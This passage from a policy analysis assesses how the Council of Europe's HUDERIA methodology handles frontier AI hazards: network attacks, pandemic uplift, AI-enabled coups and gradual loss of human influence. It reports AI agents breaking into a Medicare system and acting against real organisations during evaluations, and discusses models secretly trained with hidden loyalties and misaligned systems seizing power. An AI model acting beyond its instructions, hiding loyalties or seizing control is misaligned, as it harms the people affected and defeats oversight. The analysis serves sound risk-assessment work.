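Used this way, the list works for four of the five targets and would also lead the developer to consider democracy and the rule of law. The description of area 17 supports this reading, since it includes "cybersecurity threats" among the ways AI can endanger the rule of law. But the Council's instructions for mapping start from the activities near which the system will operate, so a team would have no reason to look up courts unless it already suspected that its model could attack one.

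### Developer or deployer

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers. It also offers the model to companies that build products on it, known as deployers, through its own programming interface and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. The Council has not yet published its guidance on roles, so these companies have to work out for themselves who assesses what.

Suppose a hotel chain builds a booking assistant on the model. The chain's assessor can easily describe the purpose, the guests and the data, and can check whether the assistant gives everyone fair prices. The chain cannot realistically test whether the underlying model can break into networks, because it has no simulated network to test it on and its version of the model has safeguards. The assistant would probably refuse a request to attack something, so the assessor would learn little about what the model could do if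 somebody got around the safeguards.

The developer can find out whether a model can break into networks by switching off its safeguards, running expensive tests and giving outsiders early access, as OpenAI did when AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It also sees how customers use the model across many products, but it generally doesn't know which systems each customer connects to the model. Those connections matter a great deal for an agent. A booking assistant that can only read room prices has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than one with a staff account on the hotel's network.

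It makes sense for the developer to assess what the model can do and for each deployer to assess what its product lets the model reach. HUDERIA's A.2.1 already lets a team connect the two by citing existing assessments as supporting documents. The hotel chain could attach the developer's test results and AISI's findings, then concentrate on the model's permissions. Without this division, thousands of deployers could each reasonably conclude that their product adds almost nothing to the danger, as the six language model developers did in the Romanian example.

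In the Medicare case the division would not have mattered, since OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent. OpenAI knew, or could have known, what the agent could do and that it could reach the internet.

The arrangement works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can test such a model before publication but cannot monitor its use afterwards or restore safeguards that somebody has removed. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models had attack skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since then. If they do, people will be able to run models with Astra's skills on their own computers, and many of them will not write an assessment.

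### Models that nobody has released

At first sight, the Framework Convention's exclusion for research covers the research model in September, and perhaps the agent in June.

The exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law probably brings both back under the treaty. Potential interference is enough, and an agent with internet access that tries to obtain non-public medical data could easily interfere with someone's privacy, even if the Medicare agent did not. OpenAI found no sign that it had read personal information. AISI's case is even clearer. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine evaluation of attack skills.

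In practice, someone has to apply the exception before testing starts. A laboratory that believes its test environment is sealed will conclude that testing cannot interfere with anyone's rights, so the treaty does not apply. If it is wrong, it will usually find out afterwards. The exclusion therefore depends, as COBRA does, on whether the people in charge have thought of the hazard.

HUDERIA has no such exclusion, so a laboratory could apply it to a model on the first day of training. Starting early makes sense because unreleased models may lack the safeguards that public ones have, and the Medicare breach shows that a model can cause harm without outside users. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's safety measures included an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) that could block its internal use. A HUDERIA assessment could take place at the same point.

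### How far an open list can go

A defender of the lists would reply to this criticism that they were never meant to be complete. The Council calls them illustrative and open-ended, and expects users to adapt them as technology develops. Nobody could write a complete catalogue of what frontier models might do, and any attempt would be out of date within months, while general words such as "misuse" last longer. The lists date from November 2025, months before any model had completed even AISI's easier simulation, and they still contain suitable questions for Zero Energy.

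This is a good defence where the hazard is already known. After the news of 2026, a team at a frontier laboratory would be negligent to leave hacking out of its assessment, and the wording of list F would be a poor excuse.

An open list helps assessors identify only the hazards they already suspect. A team answering B.6.7 about the latest frontier model in November 2025 could reasonably have written that the model might help a skilled attacker with parts of an attack. A team answering it in December 2026 would write that such a model can take over a hardened simulated network by itself for $168. The lists gave both teams a place to record the hazard, but the difference between their answers comes entirely from tests outside COBRA, which showed how serious the hazard had become.

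COBRA includes evaluation, in B.6.3, but mainly to catch errors, flaws and biases in how a model works. A model that breaks into a network has performed very well by the usual measures of quality, so a team looking for defects could see the result as a success.

Test results also go out of date. In September 2026, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's attack skills on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" category. An assessor who relied on these results could have concluded that the best-protected targets were still out of reach. The Zero Energy results make that conclusion much more doubtful, even though the two tests used different targets. HUDERIA's advice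 to review assessments more often in fast-moving fields is right, but here that would have to mean a review for every new model and probably every few months in between.

Capability tests have a similar weakness to the lists, because testers also look for what they suspect. AISI built a simulated network because it was already worried about hacking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach differently, by reviewing records of what its agents had done. Such a review can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, but in this case it did so only after the agent had broken into a government system.

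A team could add both methods to COBRA without changing the Council's text. During scoping, it would record the model's purpose, the most the model has been able to do with its safeguards off, and who tested it and when. It would also look up the possible targets in lists E and F and check the records of earlier runs for anything that went beyond instructions. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to test for dangerous capabilities, but under HUDERIA a company would have to think of doing so itself.

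## A pandemic started with a model's help: how severity, reversibility and probability rate it

A frontier model could help someone start a pandemic by supplying expertise that the person lacks. In the hacking cases, the main difficulty was noticing the hazard. Suppose a developer's team has already noticed the pandemic hazard and listed it under physical integrity and health. The team must now decide how much it matters compared with the other listed harms, including some that are far smaller but much more likely.

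Developers have faced this problem since at least 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards for this reason. A team that uses HUDERIA has to rate the probability of a harm, and a test result that fails to rule the harm out doesn't provide one.

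The proposal behind the adopted Methodology had a formula for ranking risks, but the Methodology itself has none, so nobody can calculate where a pandemic would rank under it.

### The 2021 index

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, set out a "risk index number" for each harm a system might do. They wrote the proposal at the Alan Turing Institute, submitted it to the Council of Europe in September 2021 and posted it online in 2022. The index was part of a preliminary analysis, the forerunner of COBRA. Before a fuller assessment began, it was meant only to show a team how much consultation and risk management its system needed.

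The team rated the likelihood and gravity of twenty possible harms, from humiliation to loss of life. It had to assume the worst case when rating gravity. The levels and scores are as printed in the proposal, but the descriptions are shortened.

| Gravity | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Death; irreversible injury; ruin of whole communities' welfare; catastrophic harm to democracy or the rule of law; harm to the biosphere | 4 |
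| Critical harm | Significant and enduring damage to dignity, autonomy, personal integrity, communal life, democracy or the legal order | 3 |
| Serious harm | Temporary damage of the same kinds, or harm to the information environment | 2 |
| Moderate or minor harm | Interference with rights that causes no such damage, even temporarily | 1 |

The other two scores come from the number of people affected and the likelihood of the harm.

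| People affected | Score | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10,000 | 0.5 | Unlikely | 1 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 1 | Possible | 2 |
| 100,001–1,000,000 | 1.5 | Likely | 3 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 2 | Very likely | 4 |

A harm that certainly does not apply scores 0 for likelihood. If the team answers "unsure", the harm gets no index at all.

The formula is a plain sum:

severity = gravity + number of people affected

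risk index = severity + likelihood

The result is between 2.5 and 10 and falls into one of four classes. The team consults experts and stakeholders in every class, but about different things in each.

| Index | Risk class | What the team has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | Low | Whether people broadly accept that the risk is low |
| 5.5 to 6 | Moderate | Whether the risk is tolerable and reducible, and whether people accept that it is moderate |
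| 6.5 to 7.5 | High | Whether the risk is tolerable and reducible |
| 8 or more | Very high | Whether anything can make the risk tolerable, or whether it is unacceptable |

Risk analysts more often multiply severity by probability. Leslie and colleagues added the scores because their categories are roughly logarithmic, so adding them has much the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. This is clearest in the bands for the number of people affected, where each upper limit is ten times the one before. Ten times as many people add half a point, so one step of gravity or likelihood counts for as much as a hundred times more people.

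One of the proposal's examples contains an error that shows how easily such a scheme can confuse its users. It lists a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as "high" risk, but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is "moderate".

### The benefits system and the pandemic

A benefits system that will probably do moderate harm to 1.2 million people, for example by paying them a few days late, has an index of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, a moderate risk. A pandemic that the team considers unlikely scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, a high risk. The index ranks the pandemic first, as most people would.

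The pandemic leads by only one point, and small changes remove that lead. If the late payments are "very likely" rather than "likely", the benefits system also scores 7, so a near-certain nuisance for slightly more than a million people rates the same as an unlikely pandemic. If the harm from late payments is also serious, the benefits system scores 8, above the pandemic.

The Dutch childcare benefit could also have scored higher than the pandemic. Its 583,000 households included well over a million parents and children, and a team that rated ruinous debts as critical and likely would have reached 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. That score is reasonable for the Dutch case, which did enormous damage, but it is harder to defend ranking the case above a pandemic.

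The formula has no special rule for the highest level of gravity, so a catastrophic harm gets 4 points and is then ranked by its total score like any other harm. An unlikely harm can never score more than 7, however many people it kills, so it cannot be classed as "very high", the only class in which the team has to consider whether the risk is unacceptable. The practical effect is limited because the proposal's general recommendations are the same for the top two classes: full diligence in risk management and comprehensive consultation throughout the project.

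If a harm has a moderate or high index but the team has called it unlikely, experts and stakeholders must confirm that the probability really is low. This is probably the scheme's most useful rule for a catastrophic hazard, because it makes other people check the weakest part of the team's rating, its low estimate of the pandemic's likelihood.

Another safeguard, the oversight board, works less well. Leslie and colleagues recommended a board, with members who represent the affected communities, for systems that could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer, but only if at least one harm is also rated "possible" or more likely. A pandemic rated "unlikely" would not meet this condition, though a frontier model would probably qualify for a board anyway because of some more ordinary harm.

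The team might also be unsure whether the pandemic belonged in the index. The proposal's item on loss of life covers systems that "interact with rights-holders" in ways that kill them, but most victims of a pandemic would never have interacted with the model. The items on democracy, by contrast, explicitly cover "use or misuse".

### A million victims and a billion

The top band for people affected starts just above one million. A pandemic with exactly one million victims scores 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5. With one more victim it scores 7, the same as a pandemic with a billion victims. All three are rated high risks, so a disaster and the possible end of a civilisation get almost the same score.

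This would be easy to fix. If the bands kept growing tenfold and each added another half point, a billion people would score 3 instead of 2. The unlikely pandemic would then reach 8, which would put it in the top class. Perhaps the bands stop at a million because Leslie and colleagues were thinking of systems such as benefits software, for which a million people is a lot.

A less obvious problem is that the number covers everyone the system would affect, rather than the victims of a particular harm. It comes from an earlier question about how many people the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as well as it could, and it goes into the index unchanged for every harm. For a popular frontier model, all twenty harms would score 2 for people affected, from a rude answer to a pandemic. The fuller assessment that followed did ask for a separate estimate for each harm.

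The likelihood scale makes the most far-fetched pandemics look bigger than they are. Its lowest category, "unlikely", covers everything from "low" to "highly improbable", so a hazard with a one-in-twenty chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance both score 1. The limit on the number of people understates the worst pandemics, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

An expected-harm calculation has neither limit. It multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. In an example with invented numbers, one late payment or similar moderate harm counts as 1 unit and one death as 1,000 units. The benefits system has a 70% chance of harming all 1.2 million people, so its expected harm is 0.7 × 1,200,000 = 840,000 units. For the pandemic, the probability is the extra chance the model adds over its period of use, since a few people could presumably start one without it.

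| Case | Probability | Index | Risk class | Expected harm (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits system, 1.2 million moderate harms | 70% | 6 | Moderate | 840,000 |
| Pandemic, 1 million deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 6.5 | High | 1 million |
| Pandemic, 10 million deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 7 | High | 10 million |
| Pandemic, 1 billion deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 7 | High | 1 billion |
| Pandemic, 10 million deaths | 1 in 1 million | 7 | High | 10,000 |

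The last three rows have the same index, but their expected harms differ by a factor of up to 100,000. On these numbers, the expected harm from the worst pandemic is more than a thousand times that from the benefits system, while the expected harm from the least probable pandemic is only a small fraction of that from the benefits system.

The table is precise, but it depends on two numbers that nobody knows. A reader who thinks a death is as bad as a million late payments, or who puts the probability at one in a hundred thousand, will get a very different table. The calculation also treats deaths as interchangeable, which many people find objectionable. It is still useful, mainly for showing how much the answer depends on those two numbers.

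### Triage: from a reason to check to a reason to stop

For an unlikely catastrophe, the loss of the formula matters less than what happened to the word "unlikely".

In the 2021 proposal, an unlikely harm with a moderate or high index needed outside confirmation. Even when the index was low, experts and stakeholders still had to agree that the risk was low. The text the Council of Europe adopted lets a team skip the rest of the assessment if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Because the wording is "or" rather than "and", a team can drop a harm as large as a pandemic solely because it is improbable.

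Two sentences later in the same paragraph, the Council of Europe says that serious potential impacts may justify a range of responses. The pandemic is both unlikely and extremely serious, and the text leaves unclear which of these takes priority. A conscientious team would continue the assessment, but a team with a release date next week would have a defensible reason to stop, and nobody could show that it had departed from HUDERIA.

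The Council understandably included the exit to keep the process from becoming "onerous" for systems with little risk. Most systems could do something terrible through some far-fetched chain of events, and a company that makes a spelling checker should not have to assess pandemic risk. But the wording does not distinguish a far-fetched chain of events from one that the developer has tested for and failed to exclude.

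The Council of Europe's adopted text also gives probability more influence later in the process, when the team decides what to mitigate first. In the 2021 proposal, probability mattered mainly in the preliminary analysis. Leslie and colleagues told the team to prioritize mitigation by relative severity, following the United Nations' guidance on business and human rights. They quoted the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which holds that severity "does not include consideration of probability". A pandemic would have gone to the top of such a plan. The adopted text has the team consider "relative probability and severity" together, so the pandemic could end up well down the list.

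The Council's suggestions for combining the ratings cover grave harms to few people and slight harms to many, but not grave harms to many, such as a pandemic. The Council may have thought this case too obvious to mention, and any sensible method would rank such a harm first if all the harms were equally probable. But the Council gives no advice on the hard question of how far a low probability should lower that ranking.

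### Probability when there is hardly any information

The Council of Europe links probability to the available information. This works for the employment agency's hiring tool, which has a record of past decisions, but there are no past cases to count for a pandemic that somebody starts with a model's help.

Read literally, that link equates little information with low probability, so a developer that never tested its model for biological misuse would rate the hazard lower than one that tested carefully and found worrying signs. This perverse result can hardly be intended. A better reading is that information determines how confident a team can be in its estimate, and the Methodology leaves room for this by allowing qualitative judgment and expert insight. It would help if the text explicitly distinguished confidence from probability.

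The lack of past cases is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that capable models have been on sale for four years without helping to start a pandemic. If the yearly chance had been 10%, which is very high, the probability of four years without such a pandemic would still have been 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The record therefore does very little to rule out even a risk that high. It also covers only older models, which were less capable than the one under assessment.

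Tests supply better information about some of the steps that could lead to a pandemic. They can measure what information a model can provide and how much it improves a novice's work, but not how many people want to start a pandemic, how many of those would turn to a model, or whether the authorities would contain an outbreak. A team could estimate each step and multiply the results, but a single figure would hide the uncertainty. If there are four steps and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

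The team can get around this difficulty by asking how probable the pandemic would have to be to matter as much as the next harm on the list. In the invented example, 10 million deaths count as 10 billion units, so the pandemic matches the benefits system's 840,000 units at a probability of about 1 in 12,000. For a billion deaths, the threshold is about 1 in 1.2 million. The team then only has to judge whether it can confidently place the risk below the threshold. Often it can't, and the hazard stays on the list. This takes far less knowledge than a point estimate, although the threshold still depends on how the team weighs a death against a late payment.

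Another way is to rate the probability "unknown", as in the Romanian example. The 2021 proposal partly took this approach. A team that was unsure whether its system could cause deaths was supposed to find out, with expert help if necessary, before continuing the project. This is stricter than any score, but it assumes that the team can find out. If the uncertainty can't be resolved, the instruction would halt the project permanently, and the team would be strongly tempted to tick "unlikely" instead. The adopted passages on triage contain no instruction for a team that is unsure.

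### Reversibility and the dead

Leslie and colleagues did not include reversibility as a variable in the 2021 index, but left it for the fuller assessment, in which the people at risk could help judge it. The index still partly reflects reversibility through its gravity levels, where catastrophic harm includes "irreversible injury", critical harm is "enduring" and serious harm is "temporary".

The proposal had a separate table for the later stage, with four degrees of "remediability", its word for reversibility. A harm has high remediability if people can overcome it without any problem, such as time spent correcting their details. Extra costs and stress are examples of medium remediability, economic loss and worsening health of low, and death of very low. The table does not appear in the adopted Methodology.

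The adopted text makes reversibility one of the variables from the beginning, which is an improvement for permanent harms. But the variable still concerns how far affected persons can return to their earlier situation, which is impossible for those who have died. Any team will correctly enter "irreversible", but this adds no information once it has entered "death" under scale.

Reversibility also doesn't help the team compare a fatal accident with a pandemic. One death is already as irreversible as a harm can be for the person concerned, so a pandemic cannot score any worse. Only scope separates the two, and a team that describes scope in words such as "very wide" may lose most of that difference, much as the 2021 index did.

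The definition fits the survivors better. People with lasting illness, orphans and families who lost their income could all recover to some degree, and how much help they needed would vary with their age and money, which is consistent with the Methodology. A team could fill in these rows properly, but it should make sure that a long list of partly reversible harms to survivors doesn't make the whole event look more reversible than it is.

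A team assessing an outbreak most needs to know whether anyone can stop it once it has begun. This question is about the course of events rather than about restoring a person, and the answer may change from day to day in the first weeks. The Methodology comes close to it in one place, where it mentions that delay can make a harm less reversible and that a team may have to set its priorities accordingly. A developer could also ask whether it can reverse its own decisions. It can, within minutes, withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

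The lower half of the mitigation hierarchy, restoration and compensation, is nearly useless in this case, because nobody can restore the dead and no company could compensate a billion families. The team has to avoid the harm or make it less likely before release.

### What happened to the index

No public document explains why the Council of Europe dropped the index, but the surviving papers show roughly when it did so and what replaced it.

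The index had disappeared by May 2022, eight months after the Turing Institute submitted it. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), a paper by the secretariat of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposed to build largely on the Turing Institute's work but mentioned no index. It also introduced an early version of the triage exit. Context-based risk analysis would be a "threshold test", and systems that did not seem likely to pose significant risks would need no further assessment.

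The outline also contains the most likely reason for the change. The secretariat assumed that national authorities are usually better placed than an international body to make regulatory choices, and that they should have a "margin of appreciation", a term from European human rights law for the leeway states have. A fixed formula with fixed thresholds would have removed much of that leeway. But the secretariat also promised objective criteria and a uniform approach, so the outline contains the same tension as the treaty's explanatory report.

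In September 2022 the secretariat and its consultant, Leslie, presented the outline to the committee. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, they described HUDERIA as a general methodology "rather than a specific tool". That November the committee chair's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (Council of Europe, 2022) still described HUDERIA's purpose as helping national authorities implement the future treaty.

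The clearest statement comes from an undated draft, marked confidential, that the civil liberties group Statewatch has put online. It appears to be later than the outline, since the Council of Europe's secretariat was still working on the methodology in May 2022 and had drafted it by the time of this text. In the text, the secretariat listed scale, scope and likelihood as variables that "would need to be part of the calculus", but left the formula, "whether qualitative or quantitative", to the discretion of the states that joined the treaty.

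The text adopted in November 2024 went further than the draft. It says the variables "may be employed", whereas the draft treated them as necessary, and it lets the authorities "or, where applicable, the AI project teams" choose the method. A single formula chosen by a government would at least make ratings comparable across that country's companies, but when each project team chooses, a developer can pick the method after seeing the hazards.

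The wish to leave room for national choice is the best explanation on the available evidence, though it remains an inference. Another possible explanation is concern about innovation, since some delegations warned in September 2022 that the treaty should not burden it too much, but that warning was about the treaty. The drafters may also have worried about the known weaknesses of risk scores. None of these papers connects either concern with the index.

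### The missing Resource D

The index may have been kept for a time as Resource D, which the committee left out of the COBRA Resources. The Council of Europe's 2026 volume does not describe what Resource D contained.

Two other records might have contained more detail, but neither mentions D. They are the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2025), from the meeting that adopted the COBRA Resources, and the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA)* (2025), a paper for the governments of the EU's member states.

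The footnotes on context-based risk analysis in the November 2024 Methodology already skip Resource D. They refer to Resources A, B, C, E and F, which had not yet been adopted. So by then the drafters had either reserved the letter D for something or removed it.

D's place between the lists of risk factors (A to C) and the lists for mapping impacts (E and F) is weak evidence that it was not the lost index. In 2021 the questions on risk factors ended with a group about rights and freedoms, which has no separate list among A to C, so a fourth list of risk factors would fit at D. A method for combining the ratings would more naturally come after F, because a team combines them only once it has mapped the impacts. This is a guess from the order of the letters, and the committee's working papers could easily refute it.

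### Numbers or judgement

The first argument for a formula is that people can check it. The mistaken example in the 2021 proposal is a small embarrassment, but anyone can find the mistake by redoing the arithmetic. If a team following the adopted text writes that a pandemic is "a moderate concern overall", readers have no calculation to check. A formula also makes the result harder to manipulate, since a team that wants a lower class has to lower a particular score and defend it. And it would let outsiders compare two laboratories' ratings of the same hazard, which nobody can do when each has its own method.

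The scores look more exact than they are. The 2021 scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A catastrophic harm scores 4 and a minor one scores 1, but that does not make the catastrophic harm four times as bad. Leslie and colleagues acknowledged the long-standing criticism of risk matrices and the "possible coarseness" of their own results, and relied on later consultations to correct the errors. That defence is fair for a preliminary tool, but much less so if a busy company treats the index as final.

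The objection from human rights law is more fundamental, and they conceded much of it in their footnotes. Human rights have no set ranking, so no table can establish that one matters more than another. Severity also depends on context. Under the United Nations' principles, it is relative to the other harms the same business might do, so a universal scale for it is rather odd. They wrote that human rights risks "cannot be reduced to any sort of quantified cost-benefit ...".

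Lawyers worry about the index because adding scores can rank many small annoyances above one person's right to life. A minor harm that is very likely and affects more than a million people scores 7, while a possible death in a system that affects fewer than 10,000 people scores 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5. One of the main purposes of human rights is to protect individuals from being outweighed in this way. Not all specialists in the field reject graded scales, however. The 2021 proposal adapted its table of remediability from one that Mantelero and Esposito had devised for human rights assessments of AI.

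The legal objection to calculation is weaker than usual for a pandemic. The worry is that calculating will lead a team to sacrifice a few people for the convenience of many, but in a pandemic everyone is in danger together. Refusing to calculate doesn't protect anyone's right to life if the team then drops the hazard at triage. Relying on judgement doesn't remove the trade-off either, because a team that spends its budget on late payments has still weighed them against the pandemic, even if it used no numbers.

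A rule could keep the best part of the 2021 scheme without the sums. If an impact could kill very large numbers of people, the team could not end the assessment at triage on the ground that the impact is unlikely, unless experts outside the company had confirmed the estimate. The team would not have to rank rights or calculate an exact probability. The Council of Europe already permits such a rule, since users may combine the variables through "rules-based procedures", but a developer would have to adopt it voluntarily.

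The rule also needs a trigger, because one can imagine almost any software contributing to mass death. A workable trigger would be a credible test that fails to rule out serious help from a model. This would have applied to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but would never apply to the maker of a spelling checker. A company could avoid the trigger by not testing, so the rule would have to treat an untested capable model like one that failed the test.

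## AI-assisted seizure of power and gradual loss of human influence: harm to institutions

A democracy can stop working without anyone dying and while most people go to work as usual. A team assessing a pandemic could estimate the number of victims, but a team assessing this kind of harm might not find any at first. Two arguments from 2025 describe how AI could cause it. In one, a small group uses AI to seize power. In the other, people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power. Both arguments start from the observation that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and that this need has protected those people.

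HUDERIA ought to do better here than on the pandemic, because areas 16 and 17 cover democracy and the rule of law directly.

### How a small group could take power

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough members got into the building to vote against the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

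Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Anyone who takes or keeps power illegally needs many helpers, including soldiers to use force and officials to run the state.
2. Some of these people may refuse, warn others or work slowly, which makes a coup risky and often stops it.
3. AI systems that could do the same jobs as well as people would make the helpers unnecessary.
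4. Whoever controlled those systems could then take power with a very small group, or even alone, including in an established democracy.

One person or a small group could gain control in several ways. A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to pass security tests and act for them only after an army or ministry has installed it. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone else.

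No army has replaced its soldiers with AI, and armies are usually careful about new equipment. This is more a reason to doubt the argument's urgency than its logic, because the argument concerns AI that surpasses people at most of the relevant work, and a coup needs only part of an army.

A better objection is that AI systems could refuse too. A model trained to obey the constitution might be harder to bribe or frighten than a colonel. Davidson and colleagues largely accept this, and they recommend rules against helping with coups and audits for secret loyalties. But such rules protect a country only while the plotters cannot retrain or replace the model. Unlike a soldier's conscience, the software might well be changed on a president's orders.

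Courts, opposition parties and rival companies could also use AI to detect and resist a plot. This objection is strong if capable models are widely available, which is partly why Davidson and colleagues want developers to share access with several independent parties. It is much weaker if one group develops far more capable AI than the rest.

Some people worry more about AI systems that take power for themselves. According to a comment beneath the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups*, people attempting an AI-enabled coup would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. They would therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from their users', to seize power for themselves.

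Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the best-equipped group will be and who will be able to change the models' instructions. An assessor can hardly forecast that lead, but can more easily investigate who is able to change the instructions, because contracts and access records should show this.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that needs no plotters and no sudden jump in AI capabilities. Their argument has six steps:

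1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
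5. Losses spread from one system to another, as when a company uses its wealth to influence laws that make it richer.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, possibly even to secure their own survival.

People have had implicit influence over states largely because states needed productive taxpayers, willing security forces and officials, and a public that mostly obeyed the law voluntarily. These needs gave governments reasons to educate people and give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits with today's "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and are often less responsive to their citizens.

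People could lose influence without an obvious disaster. In relative disempowerment, crime could fall, public services could improve and elections could continue, while politicians relied on AI to advise on laws, write them and explain what they mean. People might be richer than ever but have little say. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people would struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

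Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not repeat the pattern of earlier technologies, which destroyed jobs but generally left people better off. Those technologies automated narrow tasks, so workers could move to others, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all thinking work. They also doubt that people would notice the problem and stop it. A company or country that kept humans in charge might lose to competitors that did not, and companies that gained from automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

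Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters' control over the state, and the state's control over the economy, may not protect people, because influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. They cite the tobacco industry, which has used its wealth to shape both policy and culture. Remedies can also shift the loss of influence from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are better off, but they now depend on a government that depends less on them.

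Norway complicates the comparison with rentier states because it has a great deal of oil and remains a healthy democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil in 1969, so good institutions may be able to survive a large income that citizens did not earn. However, oil never replaced Norway's teachers, police officers or civil servants. The state still needs its people for almost everything except part of its revenue, so Norway's experience is only mildly reassuring about a state that needs its people for very little.

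Another criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that several such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. But if millions of people lost their wages, companies could lose the customers whose spending pays for better AI, or angry voters could stop the process while they still had the means. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, one could reply that rivalry between states could keep the investment going.

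The mechanism is plausible, but its strength is unknown. Kulveit and colleagues say that the implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That also makes their claim hard to test. If states stay responsive mainly because of laws, elections and habit, losing economic bargaining power would matter much less than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

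In both scenarios, there is no obvious person to complain, at least in the early stages. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, explains why the law has trouble with such cases. She distinguishes three kinds of harm and notes that a biased facial recognition system can cause all three at once.

- **Individual harm** wrongfully damages the interests of an identifiable person, such as a woman whom the system treats worse because of her skin colour.
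- **Collective harm** is the sum of these harms across a group, in this case all the people of colour whom the system treats in this way.
- **Societal harm** damages an interest of society as a whole and goes beyond that sum. Everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people whom the cameras never record.

EU law largely relies on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often don't. They may not know that a system has harmed them or be able to prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem). People may accept a practice because they gain from it, even though it harms others (the egocentrism problem). A citizen who gets a tax refund in a minute instead of a month has little reason to object that an AI agent approved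 it, even if losing human tax officials eventually weakens a check on the government.

Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many uses of AI that each do little damage. Responsibility for it is spread across the components of a system, the staff of an organisation and networks of organisations. The problem has persisted since 2021. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems still fall outside the EU's rules, which focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm.

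HUDERIA avoids some of these difficulties because an assessor can act before harm occurs and without a complaint. But the assessor still rates harm to affected groups, and most of the law the Council of Europe cites concerns individual rights.

Smuha looked to environmental law for a solution, since pollution is also slow, cumulative and often slight for each person. Environmental law requires public impact assessments, provides for independent monitoring and lets people demand information or challenge a decision without proving that it hurt them. She proposed that a public body assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it, publish the result and let interested people comment. HUDERIA now offers a method for such an assessment, but doesn't require anyone to carry it out, publish it or consult the people interested.

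### What HUDERIA and the treaty offer

HUDERIA's guidance on combining ratings is its most useful sentence for both scenarios. For democracy and the rule of law, the Council of Europe suggests that a method may take account of "high scope and long-lasting effects" on persons, institutions and society in general. A team can therefore give a high rating to the loss of an independent parliament without first identifying a citizen whose rights it violated. This suits the gradual scenario particularly well, because a slight loss of influence for everybody over several decades is both wide and long-lasting.

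The guidance on scope supports this reading. When assessing how long an impact lasts, the team can consider its effect on democracy or the rule of law as well as its effect on a right.

The sentence is optional, and it mentions the breadth and duration of an effect but not its gravity, which the parallel suggestion for human rights mentions twice. This omission is a weakness because disabling one constitutional court for a week would be a narrow and short effect by those measures, yet a week might be all that a group needed to take power.

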